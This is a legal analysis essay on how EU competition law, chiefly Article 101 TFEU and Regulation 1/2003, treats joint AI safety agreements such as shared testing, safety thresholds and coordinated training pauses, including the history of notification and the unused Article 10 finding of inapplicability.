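# Legal certainty for joint AI safety agreements under EU competition law

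## The law that joint AI safety agreements face, and the risks firms want removed

In a joint AI safety agreement, competing AI developers agree to do, share or refrain from something to reduce the risks of their systems. For example, two companies might test each other's models, or several might promise to hold back any model that fails a common safety test. In the European Union, such agreements come under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that meet four conditions. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the article alongside the competition authorities and courts of the member states.

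Until 2004, companies could submit an agreement to the Commission and ask for an exemption. Today they decide for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, a system known as self-assessment, and they bear the risk of being wrong. The Commission can still offer some reassurance, through a formal decision or various types of letter. The value of that reassurance to an AI developer depends on which risks the developer faces.

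### What AI developers might agree on

The least restrictive agreements are those to share safety information. A developer tells its rivals about a security flaw, an accident or a dangerous behaviour that it has found in a model, and each rival remains free to decide how to respond. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, announced such an agreement among its members. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists those members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and notes that very few details of the mechanism are public. The difficulty under competition law is that safety information can also reveal other things to rivals. For example, a report on a dangerous capability can show how far an unreleased model has advanced.

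Joint testing goes further. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal evaluations on the other's models. They tested only publicly released models, which Felstead considers a possible shortcoming. Testing before release would catch problems earlier, but it would also show each company the other's next product. Developers could also pool computing power for safety work, or jointly build models solely for evaluation.

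A common safety threshold restricts developers more than a common method of measuring risk. Developers who agree only on how to measure a risk can still decide for themselves what to release. If they also agree not to release any model above a certain level of risk, each gives up the freedom to sell a product that the others are holding back.

The coordinated pause and the compute limit, which caps how much computation developers use to train a model, are among the more restrictive agreements. The most detailed pause proposal is a 2023 scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead sets out step by step. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The other developers receive notice of the failure and also stop work on similar models. Work resumes only after the capability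 has been investigated and certain safety thresholds are met.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of this scheme, and the legal risk depends heavily on which one is used. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, without any commitment. They might sign a contract with one another. They might each sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one developer's model failed a test. Or a law might require the pause. Competition law on agreements does not cover a decision that a company truly takes alone, and according to Felstead's analysis of US law, a pause required by law is not a violation either. A contract between rivals carries considerable risk. The auditor version involves no contract between rivals, but one company's failed test still halts other companies' work, and Felstead thinks it may function as a coordinated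 limit on output.

### Article 101, paragraph by paragraph

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, break the prohibition in Article 101(1) TFEU into four elements: an agreement or similar coordination between "undertakings", a possible effect on trade between member states, the object or effect of restricting competition, and an appreciable effect on competition.

An undertaking is any person or body engaged in economic activity, whether or not it seeks profit, so non-profit status does not protect a laboratory or an industry forum. Keeping an arrangement informal does not help much either, because the article also covers gentlemen's agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without making a binding agreement. An agreement can infringe the article even if it is never carried out. OpenAI's "Assist Clause",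 for example, is a pledge to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence and to start helping it. Hua and Belfield warn that companies could infringe the article as soon as they agree to be bound by such a pledge, even if the event that triggers it never occurs.

An agreement restricts competition "by object" when it is by nature harmful enough that nobody needs to prove its effects. The standard examples are fixing prices, limiting output, and exchanging information that reduces uncertainty about how a competitor will behave. Any other agreement infringes paragraph 1 only if it restricts competition "by effect", which requires a fuller study of the market. That study may be hard to carry out in AI, because products change quickly and the relevant market may not exist yet. A company benefits considerably from keeping its agreement out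 of the object category, because its opponent must then show what the agreement does in practice.

The article also applies to companies headquartered outside the EU if they implement an agreement in the EU, or if the agreement has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there. Hua and Belfield expect this to cover most agreements between large AI companies, whose markets are likely to be global.

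Paragraph 2 makes a prohibited agreement void, so that no party can enforce it in court.

Paragraph 3 exempts agreements that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve the production or distribution of goods or promote technical or economic progress, and consumers must receive a fair share of the resulting benefit. It may impose only restrictions that are indispensable to these aims, and it must not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

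The rules of proof and procedure are in the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), in force since 1 May 2004. Under Article 2, whoever alleges an infringement must prove it, but a firm that invokes the exemption must prove that its agreement meets all four conditions. The EU courts expect "convincing arguments and evidence" from such a firm, and Hua and Belfield add that an agreement that restricts competition by object can qualify in theory but seldom does so easily. Article 1 requires no prior decision, so an agreement is lawful or unlawful from its first day, depending on whether it meets the four conditions. The parties may not find out which until years later, when somebody challenges it.

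Block exemption regulations reduce legal uncertainty for some kinds of cooperation, such as joint research and development, by exempting every agreement in the category that meets their conditions. The Commission can still withdraw the exemption in an individual case, as can a national authority within its own territory.

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), it planned to publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among the member states to follow in 2027 at the earliest.

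### Five exposures

A firm that signs a joint AI safety agreement and is wrong about Article 101 faces five separate legal risks, here called exposures. A given form of reassurance may remove one exposure without removing the others.

The first risk is a Commission fine. Article 23 of Regulation 1/2003 caps it at 10% of the undertaking's total worldwide turnover in the preceding business year, across all products. For example, a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, of which €3 billion comes from AI models, could be fined up to €4 billion, more than its whole AI business earns in a year. The actual amount depends on the gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Commission can impose a fine only if the firm acted intentionally or negligently. Firms are still exposed if they work through an industry body. Where the infringement relates to the members' activities, the body itself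 can be fined up to 10% of the combined turnover of the members active on the affected market, and if it cannot pay, it must call on its members for the money. The Commission has five years to act, but for a continuing agreement the period starts only on the day the infringement ends, and each investigative step restarts it, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

Exposure 2 is a Commission order to stop. Hua and Belfield reject the idea that large companies could simply accept a fine and continue with a safety measure they believe in, because the Commission can also order the conduct to end. If a firm disobeys, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, which for the €40 billion developer comes to about €5.5 million a day. Microsoft paid such a penalty in 2006, at €1.5 million a day and €280.5 million in total. In urgent cases the Commission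 can also impose interim measures before it has completed its investigation, based on a first-sight finding of infringement. For a safety agreement, an order to stop may well be worse than a fine, since it ends the protection that the firms wanted.

Exposure 3 is action by a national competition authority. Each member state has at least one, and under Article 5 of Regulation 1/2003 they can all apply Article 101, order an infringement to end and impose the fines set out in their national law. They cannot use national competition law to prohibit an agreement between firms that affects trade between member states and that Article 101 permits. But they can interpret Article 101 differently from the Commission as long as the Commission has neither taken a decision on the agreement nor opened proceedings. If one authority is dealing with a case, the others may suspend theirs but need not. A firm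 that asks a national authority for reassurance can obtain at most a decision that this authority sees no grounds to act itself.

Exposure 4 arises in the national courts, which may find the agreement void. If three developers signed a pause that was void and one secretly continued training, the other two could not enforce the contract, despite having lost months of work. A court may also award damages to anyone the agreement harmed, such as customers who paid more or waited longer for a product. The right to full compensation grew out of the case law of the EU's highest court. Directive 2014/104 reaffirmed that right and extended it to parallel infringements of national competition law, as the Court of Justice of the EU (2026) recounts in an overview of its case law.

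The Damages Directive (Official Journal of the European Union, 2014) defines full compensation as actual loss, lost profit and interest, and rules out punitive or multiple damages. The most worrying provision for a cautious firm is Article 11, which makes firms that infringe together jointly and severally liable. If three developers together cause €900 million of harm, the victims can collect the whole sum from any one of them. That developer may then recover contributions from the other two according to their relative responsibility, but it bears the risk that one of them cannot pay. A small or medium-sized company with less than 5% of the market may owe damages only to its own direct and indirect purchasers if full liability would ruin it and it did not lead the infringement.

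Public enforcement also makes private damages claims easier to bring. A national authority's final infringement decision is conclusive proof of the infringement in damages cases before the courts of the same country, and at least prima facie evidence elsewhere in the EU. Claimants have at least five years to sue once the infringement has ended and they know, or should know, about it. Courts presume that a cartel caused harm, although the defendants may rebut this. The recitals to the Damages Directive justify the presumption by the secrecy of cartels, which is a poor reason to apply it to a published safety agreement. But the directive's definition of a cartel covers agreements between competitors that aim to coordinate their behaviour on the market, and it does not mention secrecy.

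A firm can owe damages even if the Commission did not fine it. Hua and Belfield give the example of Mastercard, which the Commission had only ordered to end an infringement. When they wrote, a claimant in the United Kingdom was seeking £14 billion from the company on behalf of 46 million consumers.

Exposure 5 is action outside the EU, above all in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. US courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harm under the "rule of reason", but they ordinarily condemn price fixing, market division and limits on output "per se", without considering benefits. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a contractual pause would fall into the per se category, which would prevent the developers from making the kind of argument that Article 101(3) allows. Two federal agencies and the state attorneys general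 can sue, and the Department of Justice can bring criminal charges. Most cases come from private plaintiffs, who receive three times their loss if they win under the Clayton Act. The €900 million of harm in the example above would become €2.7 billion in damages. The United Kingdom also applies its own version of Article 101, and no Commission guidance or decision binds American or British courts on their own country's law.

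### Why a lawful agreement may go unsigned

Felstead argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action can deter firms from cooperating on safety, even where the fear is unfounded. Hua and Belfield say much the same of legal uncertainty in the EU. Felstead's evidence includes a request by Anthropic for guidance. Anthropic is one of several AI companies that have asked for legal cover, and such companies have an interest in describing the obstacle as large. Still, firms' incentives are consistent with the claim in both works that legal risk can discourage cooperation.

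If lawyers for the developer with €40 billion in turnover estimate a 1% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is €40 million, before damages, legal fees and the distraction of an investigation. The Commission's inquiry into Google Search lasted eight years. The company's own share of the benefit from an agreement may be small, because a safer industry also benefits the public and competitors that did not sign. Refusing creates no liability under Article 101, and the company can continue its safety work alone. It may therefore turn down an agreement that its own lawyers think is probably lawful.

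The Commission's average rate of enforcement understates the risk to large AI companies. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) counts 225 Commission enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, about eleven a year for the entire economy. But Hua and Belfield expected the Commission to concentrate on digital markets, and they pointed out that rivals often drive its investigations. A developer that joined the talks and later fell behind would have both a motive to complain and the documents to support its complaint.

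Fear of breaching competition law has not stopped all cooperation, since OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information. Hua and Belfield themselves conclude that carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns. The fear probably does most to deter agreements on thresholds, pauses and compute limits, which restrict what developers build or sell. These agreements also need nearly all the leading developers to take part, because one that stays out can overtake the rest. One company's doubts about the law may therefore be enough to prevent an agreement.

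## From notification to self-assessment, 1962 to 2004

From 1962 to 2004, firms that were unsure whether an agreement was lawful could submit it to the Commission and ask. The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962) set up this procedure. It was the first regulation to implement what is now Article 101, which was originally numbered 85 and later 81 but has not changed in substance.

### How notification worked

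The treaty does not settle who may exempt an agreement. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), the governments that negotiated the treaty could not agree on this. Some wanted an authorisation system, in which a restrictive agreement is void until a public authority approves it. Others wanted any agreement that met certain conditions to be valid as soon as it was signed. The final wording allowed either system and left the choice to the Council, in which the member states' governments sit.

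In 1962 the Council chose a system of authorisation. At the time the Commission knew little about the markets it had to supervise, Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law, and there were no precedents on what the conditions for exemption meant. Firms would notify their agreements to the Commission, which would learn about the markets and tell firms whether their agreements qualified for exemption.

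A firm could ask for negative clearance or an exemption. Negative clearance certified that the Commission, on the facts it had, saw no grounds for action. An exemption covered an agreement that restricted competition but met the four conditions of paragraph 3. Only the Commission could grant an exemption, and for most agreements only after notification. National courts and authorities could apply the prohibition in paragraph 1 but could not grant exemptions. Once the Commission opened a procedure on an agreement, national authorities could no longer apply the prohibition to it.

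Exemptions ran for a fixed period, and the Commission could attach conditions to them. It could revoke an exemption if the facts changed, and retroactively if the firms had misled it. An exemption could take effect from the date of notification, but normally no earlier. If two developers had signed a pause agreement in January, notified it in June and received an exemption two years later, the exemption could have covered the agreement from the date it was notified, but the restrictions would have remained void from January to June.

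The most immediate benefit of notifying was protection from fines. Under Article 15(5), the Commission could not fine firms for what they did between notification and its decision, as long as they kept to the conduct they had described. It could lift this immunity by telling the firms, after a preliminary examination, that it considered the agreement prohibited and exemption unjustified, but it very rarely did. A firm could therefore remove exposure 1, the Commission fine, by filing a form, even if the Commission took years to reply.

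Notification did much less to make the contract enforceable. *The Rise and Fall of Provisional Validity* (Korah, 1981) describes how the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, changed its position. In 1962 it held that agreements older than Regulation 17 were provisionally valid if the parties had notified them in time. In 1973 it refused the same protection to newer agreements, which the parties carried out at their own risk even if they had notified them. If one party to a newer agreement sued the other, the national court could suspend the case until the Commission decided.

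Regulation 17 was more lenient towards two kinds of cooperation that resemble simple AI safety agreements. Firms did not have to notify an agreement whose sole object was to develop standards or apply them uniformly. Nor did they have to notify joint research to improve techniques, if every party could access and use the results. The Commission could also backdate an exemption for either kind to before any notification.

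### The backlog

By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases. To grant an exemption, it had to publish a notice inviting comments, consult a committee of national officials, then adopt and publish the decision. By 1999 it had to publish both the notice and the decision in 11 languages. According to Korah, the competition department had fewer than 300 staff around 1980, including secretaries, and the Commission adopted fewer than ten formal decisions in 1979. At that rate, it could formally decide only a small fraction of the cases it had in 1967.

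General rules removed some of the pressure. From 1962 the Commission published notices on types of agreement that it did not normally regard as restrictive, and it later issued block exemptions, including one for research and development in 1984. It closed most of the remaining files informally. In a written statement for the Court of Justice's *Procureur de la République v Giry and Guerlain* (1980), the Commission reported that firms had notified 32,017 older agreements on time and that it had closed the files on 30,840. According to its White Paper, by the late 1990s it was closing over 90% of notifications informally, and only about 6% of all the cases it closed ended in a formal decision. A firm that notified an agreement could count on immunity from fines, but it had little prospect of an exemption.

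### Comfort letters and the perfume judgments

Many firms received a comfort letter. The Commission began using these letters in the early 1970s, and by 1999 it was sending 150 to 200 a year. A director in the competition department signed the letter, which stated that, on the information available, the agreement either fell outside paragraph 1 or qualified for exemption. Because a letter was not a formal decision, the Commission could generally skip the published notice and the committee, and it had less to translate.

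Comfort letters varied in their wording and in how much assurance they gave. Korah had seen one that assured the firm it kept all the normal benefits of notification. In another, the Commission said that it planned no further steps but could still change its mind.

The Court of Justice ruled on the legal value of such letters on 10 July 1980, in a group of cases about perfume. Most French perfume makers had notified distribution networks in which only approved retailers could sell their products, and the Commission had closed their files by letter. The makers then relied on these letters in court disputes with retailers they would not supply. In *Guerlain*, which came from a Paris court, the Court of Justice held that such a letter was neither a negative clearance nor an exemption. National courts could take the Commission's opinion into account but were free to reach a different conclusion.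 They could also apply a national ban on refusing to sell, even though the Commission had closed its file under European law.

A letter closing the file could even leave a firm worse off. In *SA Lancôme and Cosparfrance Nederland BV v Etos BV* (1980), the Court of Justice held that such a letter ended the provisional validity of an older agreement. National courts, which until then had to treat the agreement as valid, now had to judge for themselves whether it infringed the article.

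Letters stating that an agreement qualified for exemption also implied that it restricted competition, since otherwise it would have needed no exemption. A national court that accepted this could not grant the exemption itself, and the Commission had not formally granted one. The court could therefore refuse to enforce the contract even though officials had concluded that it qualified for exemption.

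The European Commission nevertheless judged in the White Paper that comfort letters had "worked very well and won general acceptance". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for firms that mainly worried about the Commission itself, because its officials were unlikely to prosecute an agreement they had just declared harmless. The letters did little for firms that expected to end up in a national court.

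### The case for abolition and the fear of lost certainty

In its White Paper of April 1999, the Commission proposed abolishing notification. Its main objection was that the system brought it the wrong cases, because members of secret cartels do not notify them. In more than 35 years, the Commission had prohibited a notified agreement without a prior complaint only nine times. Notifications also took up time that officials could have spent looking for cartels. Between 1988 and 1998, only 13% of new cases were investigations the Commission had started on its own initiative.

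Firms also used notification to protect themselves from national investigations. If a company notified its agreement to the Commission and the Commission opened a procedure, the national authority had to give up the case. The law firm WilmerHale (2002) reported that companies sometimes notified only to delay national investigations. The Commission expected the EU to grow from 15 member states to more than 20, and it did not believe a single office could keep assessing thousands of agreements for all of them.

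The Commission considered several ways to repair the system instead. One was to share the power to exempt with national authorities, but that would have redistributed the notifications without reducing their number, and a national exemption would have been valid in only one country. Another was to extend to all agreements a procedure that some block exemptions already had. Under that procedure, firms notified an agreement that fell just outside the standard terms, and it became exempt if the Commission did not object within six months. This option would have suited a cautious AI developer well, but the Commission rejected it because its appeal would have led even more firms to notify, and the Commission did not have the staff to respond in time.

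The obvious objection to abolishing notification was that firms would lose legal certainty. Korah had explained in 1981 that firms need certainty while they are negotiating, before they commit money, and not only when somebody challenges the contract. If a court may later strike out the clauses that protect a firm's investment, the firm may decline to cooperate, particularly where its partners and competitors would get much of the benefit. This problem is unusually serious for joint AI safety work.

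Korah was criticising the old system, however, and did not want more notification. She proposed weighing an agreement's benefits and harms together under paragraph 1, much as US courts do under the rule of reason, so that fewer agreements would need an exemption. The Commission also considered this in the White Paper but rejected it because it would have left paragraph 3 with almost no role and, in the Commission's view, would have required a treaty change.

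The Commission told those who feared for legal certainty that firms would lose little of it and in some respects gain. It argued that an agreement that met the four conditions would be enforceable from its first day, without waiting for a decision. Decades of decisions and judgments had made the conditions much clearer than in 1962, it said, and new block exemptions and guidelines would fill the gaps. The Commission accepted that firms would have to take more responsibility. It also wanted to keep prior approval for production joint ventures, which often involve large investments and are hard to unwind, but Regulation 1/2003 contains no such procedure.

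The Commission's reply is persuasive for distribution contracts and patent licences, on which it had plenty of precedents by 1999. It is much weaker for new kinds of agreement, such as coordinated pauses in AI training, on which there is no line of decisions. A developer that has halted a training run also cannot easily recover the lost months, just as partners cannot easily dismantle a shared factory.

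### What Regulation 1/2003 changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on the implementation of the rules* followed in September 2000. Regulation 1/2003, which the Council adopted on 16 December 2002, replaced Regulation 17 on 1 May 2004.

The central change was Article 1, which removed the need for a prior decision. If the agreement between the two developers in the example met the conditions, it would be valid from its signing in January, and they would not have to notify it in June.

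Articles 5 and 6 ended the Commission's monopoly on exemptions by letting national authorities and courts apply paragraph 3 too. A court that finds a restriction of competition can then consider whether the benefits justify it, which the Paris court in the perfume litigation could not do.

Under Article 3, a national authority or court that applies its own competition law to an agreement affecting trade between member states must also apply Article 101. It may not use national competition law to prohibit an agreement that Article 101 permits. Together, these rules remove much of the risk left open by *Guerlain* that an agreement acceptable under European law could still fail under a national competition rule.

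Firms lost the immunity from fines in 2004. Before then, two developers could have notified a pause agreement and been safe from Commission fines the same day, although they could not have relied on a court to enforce the contract. Since 2004, they can enforce the contract if they have judged the law correctly, but they can be fined from the first day if they have not. This change suits firms with routine agreements and good lawyers better than firms whose agreements have no precedent, because even good lawyers cannot be sure whether an unprecedented agreement is lawful.

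Judging by one large organisation, business has not pressed for a return to notification. The Commission consulted on changes to the regulation between July and October 2025 (European Commission, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*). The International Chamber of Commerce's *Response to the European Commission Public Consultation* (2025) endorses self-assessment, saying it has worked well for two decades. The chamber understands that the Commission does not intend to change the system's logic. But the chamber represents firms across the whole economy, and most of their agreements are of familiar kinds.

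### What firms rely on instead

The European Commission holds that firms can generally assess their own agreements. According to its *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022), firms are well placed to know the facts and can draw on block exemptions, case law, past decisions and guidelines. The Commission considers this enough for a reliable assessment in the vast majority of cases, but accepts that novel questions can leave genuine uncertainty. In 2004, it issued an earlier notice offering informal guidance on such questions.

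Block exemptions offer the strongest protection, because they are regulations and bind national authorities and courts as well as the Commission. Modern exemptions set a limit on market share and list forbidden clauses. The most useful for AI safety is the one for research and development, which the Commission renewed in 2023 as Regulation 2023/1066. It covers competitors whose combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25%. All parties must have full access to the final results, much as Regulation 17 required for joint research in 1962.

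This regulation could well cover two smaller developers that jointly develop a method for detecting deception in language models. The largest developers may not qualify, since a handful of them could together exceed 25% of a market for advanced models. Exceeding that limit does not make their research unlawful, but they then have to assess it individually. With some exceptions, the regulation also does not cover agreements that limit the parties' output or sales, so adding a promise to hold back a model would put a whole research agreement outside it.

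For agreements that no block exemption covers, the Commission's 2004 guidelines on Article 101(3) explain how to apply the four conditions. Firms must show what the benefit is, how the agreement produces it, and how likely and large it is. Consumers in the affected market must be no worse off overall. These requirements are much easier to meet for a joint venture that expects to cut its costs by a tenth than for an agreement whose benefit is a lower chance of a serious accident, because nobody has a reliable figure for that chance with or without the agreement.

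The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, are the most detailed of these texts. Under them, a technical standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and the standard is accessible on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. On this basis, developers could write a common format for incident reports or a shared method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks.

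A safety threshold does not fit if its signatories have to comply with it. It then needs an individual assessment, and if it keeps products off the market, the firms may have to defend it under paragraph 3. The chapter on information exchange allows firms to share much technical information but treats exchanges about future products and production plans as potentially the most serious type. Developers that report dangerous capabilities to one another would have to remove anything that reveals a rival's release plans, which may be difficult if the capability appeared in an unreleased model.

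A separate chapter treats some sustainability standards more favourably, and these may bind the firms that sign up. Its examples of sustainability include climate protection, human rights and animal welfare. It does not mention AI safety, so a developer relying on this chapter would be arguing by analogy. The guidelines as a whole therefore give reasonable support for joint research, voluntary standards and carefully limited information sharing. They offer developers little reassurance about binding thresholds and contain no provisions specific to coordinated pauses or compute limits.

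### Who pays for a mistake

Guidelines also have less force than block exemptions. The European Court of Justice addressed this in a case about a joint agency that the French railway company SNCF and the online travel company Expedia had created to sell train tickets. The French competition authority had found an infringement and fined both companies. Expedia argued that their market shares were below the thresholds in the Commission's notice on agreements of minor importance, under which small agreements do not appreciably restrict competition.

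The European Court of Justice's *Expedia* (2013) confirms that a national authority may act against an agreement below the thresholds in the Commission's de minimis notice if the agreement appreciably restricts competition. JD Supra explains that the notice binds only the Commission. By publishing it, the Commission limited its own discretion, and it must treat firms equally and respect the expectations it has created. The Centre for Competition Policy (2013) considered this part of the ruling unsurprising. The court added that an agreement with an anti-competitive object is appreciable by its nature, whatever the firms' market shares. Two start-ups that agreed to cap their output in the name of safety could therefore not rely on their small size as a defence.

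The same reasoning applies to the Horizontal Guidelines. A developer that follows them closely has good protection against a Commission fine, but a national authority or court may read Article 101 differently.

A firm might then turn to the national authority, but the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 3 May 2011* (2011), known as Tele2 Polska, severely limits what it can obtain there. The Polish authority had investigated the telecoms company Telekomunikacja Polska for abuse of a dominant position, which Article 102 prohibits, and had found none. A competitor, Tele2 Polska, challenged how the authority had closed the case, and the Polish courts had to decide whether the authority should have declared that there was no breach of European law.

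The Court of Justice held that a national authority could not declare conduct lawful. Article 5 of Regulation 1/2003 allows it to decide only that it has no grounds to act. A declaration of lawfulness might prevent the Commission from later finding an infringement. The case concerned Article 102, but the court's reasoning referred to Article 101 as well. Chillin'Competition's *“Canada Dry” Decisions* (2011) called the ruling a bad joke and concluded that national authorities could no longer grant individual exemptions under Article 101(3). The result is odd, because the reform was meant to let national authorities apply Article 101(3). They can use it as a reason not to act against an agreement, but they cannot tell the parties that the agreement is lawful.

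The most discouraging case for a cautious firm involved Schenker and 30 other freight companies, which belonged to an Austrian conference that agreed on prices. They had sought reassurance from the Austrian Cartel Court, which declared the conference a "minor cartel" under Austrian law in 1996, and from a specialist law firm, which advised that it was permitted. The Commission made surprise inspections in 2007, and the Austrian competition authority later brought a case. A court in Vienna found the companies were not at fault, since they had relied on the Cartel Court and their lawyers.

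The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, according to its press release on the *Judgment in Case C-681/11* (2013). A firm that misjudges the law can still be fined, except in exceptional cases. It can avoid a fine if it had a legitimate expectation that its conduct was lawful, but only precise assurances from the competent authority can create that expectation. Lawyers cannot give such assurances because they are not an authority. National competition authorities cannot either, because after Tele2 Polska they have no power to declare that an agreement complies with European law. In addition, the Cartel Court had examined the conference only under Austrian law.

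A firm cannot use legal advice as a defence if the advice turns out to be wrong. Sanchez-Graells (2013), in *CJEU gives blow to competition lawyers*, concluded that a legal opinion is now worthless. That goes too far, since good advice can still keep a firm from signing an unlawful agreement.

The court's Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, had proposed a milder rule that would let firms rely on a national decision under certain conditions. European Law Blog's *The principle of fault in EU competition law* (2013) lists them. The national authority or court had to have the power to apply EU competition law and to have all the relevant information. Its decision could not be manifestly wrong, and the firm had to act in good faith. The judges instead held that an infringement is intentional or negligent if the firm cannot have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive,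 even if it did not know it was breaking the law.

Schenker and its partners had agreed on prices, and few firms could claim not to see the problem with that. Developers that shared a testing method could make that claim much more credibly. It would be harder for developers that agreed to stop training or withhold their models, because they would know they were restricting output, even if they were convinced the law allowed it.

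A firm that wants protection from fines through a legitimate expectation therefore needs a precise assurance from the Commission, the only body that can declare an agreement compatible with Article 101. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission do this by formal decision, but only on its own initiative.

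## The Article 10 decision that has never been taken

A decision under Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, called a finding of inapplicability, would offer more protection than any letter from the Commission because national authorities and courts could not contradict it. The Commission has had the power to make such a decision since 1 May 2004 but has never used it.

### When the Commission may act

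Only the Commission can start the Article 10 procedure. Article 7, by contrast, allows the Commission to prohibit an agreement either after a complaint or on its own initiative. A rival with a legitimate interest can therefore lodge a formal complaint against a safety agreement, while the developers that signed it have no right to apply for clearance. They can write to the Commission and suggest a decision. But the Commission need not make one, even if the agreement is plainly lawful, and writing would not protect them from fines as notification did before 2004.

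A decision must also be in the public interest "relating to the application of" Articles 101 and 102. This wording concerns how authorities and courts apply competition law. The benefits of safer AI would matter later, when the Commission examined the four conditions of Article 101(3). To persuade the Commission to open a case, developers would do better to argue that the law is unclear and that, for example, the French and German authorities might treat the same agreement differently.

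According to recital 14 of the regulation, the Council of the EU intended Article 10 decisions for exceptional cases, where a decision would clarify the law and keep its application consistent across the EU, in particular for new types of agreement that neither case law nor administrative practice has settled. Joint testing of unreleased models seems to fit this description well. The recital also seems broad enough to cover a coordinated pause, because it is an open question how paragraph 3 applies when the benefit is a lower risk of a serious accident. That case is more debatable, since a sceptical official could say that competition authorities have dealt with limits on output for decades and that only the motive is new.

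The Commission can find either that the agreement does not restrict competition under Article 101(1), or that it does but meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). Article 10 thus combines the old negative clearance and the old exemption. It goes further than negative clearance, which did not declare an agreement lawful. Unlike the old rules on exemption, it has no provision for an expiry date or conditions. An official might well hesitate to issue an open-ended finding about a technology that changes every few months, although the Commission could limit the finding by describing the agreement narrowly.

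Article 10 refers to "an agreement" without saying whether a draft is enough, which matters to firms that want certainty before they commit. A finding on Article 101 also does not settle whether the same conduct abuses a dominant position under Article 102. The Commission can make a separate finding on Article 102, and the largest developers would probably want both findings.

### How a decision would be adopted

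Under Article 11(6), national competition authorities lose their power to apply Articles 101 and 102 to a case once the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to one of its formal decisions, including a finding of inapplicability. If a national authority is already working on the case, the Commission must consult it before opening proceedings. Opening proceedings would therefore immediately suspend the developers' exposure to action by a national authority (exposure 3). National courts would keep their powers, but they would have to avoid judgments that conflict with the decision the Commission was considering, and could pause their own cases to do so.

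The Commission would then publish a short summary of the case and its proposed decision. Interested third parties would have at least a month to comment. For a safety agreement, they would probably include rivals outside the agreement, customers waiting for a delayed model and civil society groups. The Commission must protect business secrets when it publishes, but the public would learn of the agreement and its main terms before the developers had their decision.

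The Commission must then consult the Advisory Committee, which consists of officials from the national competition authorities. It must send the committee a summary of the case, a list of the most important documents and a preliminary draft of the decision, normally at least 14 days before the meeting. The committee gives a written opinion. The Commission must take the "utmost account" of it and tell the committee how it has done so, but can still adopt the decision if the committee disagrees. Finally, the Commission must publish the decision, with the names of the parties and the main content.

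If these steps follow one another, the minimum periods add up to about six weeks. The investigation before them would take much longer, and the regulation sets no deadline for it. To find that an agreement meets the four conditions, officials would have to collect evidence on the market, the likely harm and the expected benefits, and then justify their conclusions in writing. The parties would supply much of this evidence but would have no express right to a hearing, because Article 27 guarantees one only before the Commission prohibits an agreement, orders interim measures or imposes penalties.

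Developers would also take a risk by encouraging the Commission to begin proceedings. The regulation does not oblige it to end them with a favourable decision. If the Commission concluded that a pause agreement went further than safety required, it could switch to Article 7, prohibit the agreement and fine the parties.

### How far the finding would bind

The regulation is less clear about the effect of an Article 10 decision than about the effect of Commission decisions in general. Article 16 prohibits national courts and authorities from taking decisions that conflict with a Commission decision on the same agreement, and it makes no exception for findings of inapplicability. However, Recital 14 says that such a finding is of a "declaratory nature", which could suggest that it only states the Commission's opinion.

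Article 16 builds on the Court of Justice's *Masterfoods* judgment of 2000. An ice cream maker in Ireland lent shops freezers on condition that they stored only its products in them. The Irish High Court upheld the arrangement, but the Commission later found that it infringed the competition rules. The Court of Justice held that a national court may not contradict the Commission, even when a lower court in the same country has already reached the opposite result. *Masterfoods* involved a prohibition, though, and the EU courts have never had to decide whether a favourable finding has the same force, because the Commission has never made one.

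On the weaker reading, a finding of inapplicability would guide national courts without binding them. This reading would fit the stated aim of clarifying the law and protect third parties, who could otherwise lose the chance to prove in their national court that an agreement had harmed them.

The wording of the regulation favours the stronger reading. Article 9 lets the Commission close a case by making the firms' promised changes binding on them, and recitals 13 and 22 state that these commitment decisions do not affect the powers of national courts and authorities. Recital 14, on Article 10 decisions, contains no such reservation, which suggests that the Council did not intend one. Recitals also cannot override a regulation's articles, and Article 16 covers every Commission decision.

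The word "declaratory" also has a simpler explanation. Under the old system, an exemption changed an agreement's legal position. An agreement that meets the four conditions now needs no prior decision, so the Commission can only declare that it is already lawful. Such a declaration can still be binding, and it may apply further back in time than the old exemptions did. If two developers signed a pause agreement in January and the Commission found it lawful two years later, the finding could in principle cover the whole period since January.

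If the stronger reading is right, a finding would largely remove the four exposures that arise within the EU. The Commission could not reasonably fine or prohibit conduct it had declared lawful, at least while the facts remained the same. National authorities could not prohibit the agreement, even under their own competition law, and courts could not treat it as void under Article 101 or award damages for infringing that article. Exposure 5, action outside the EU, would remain.

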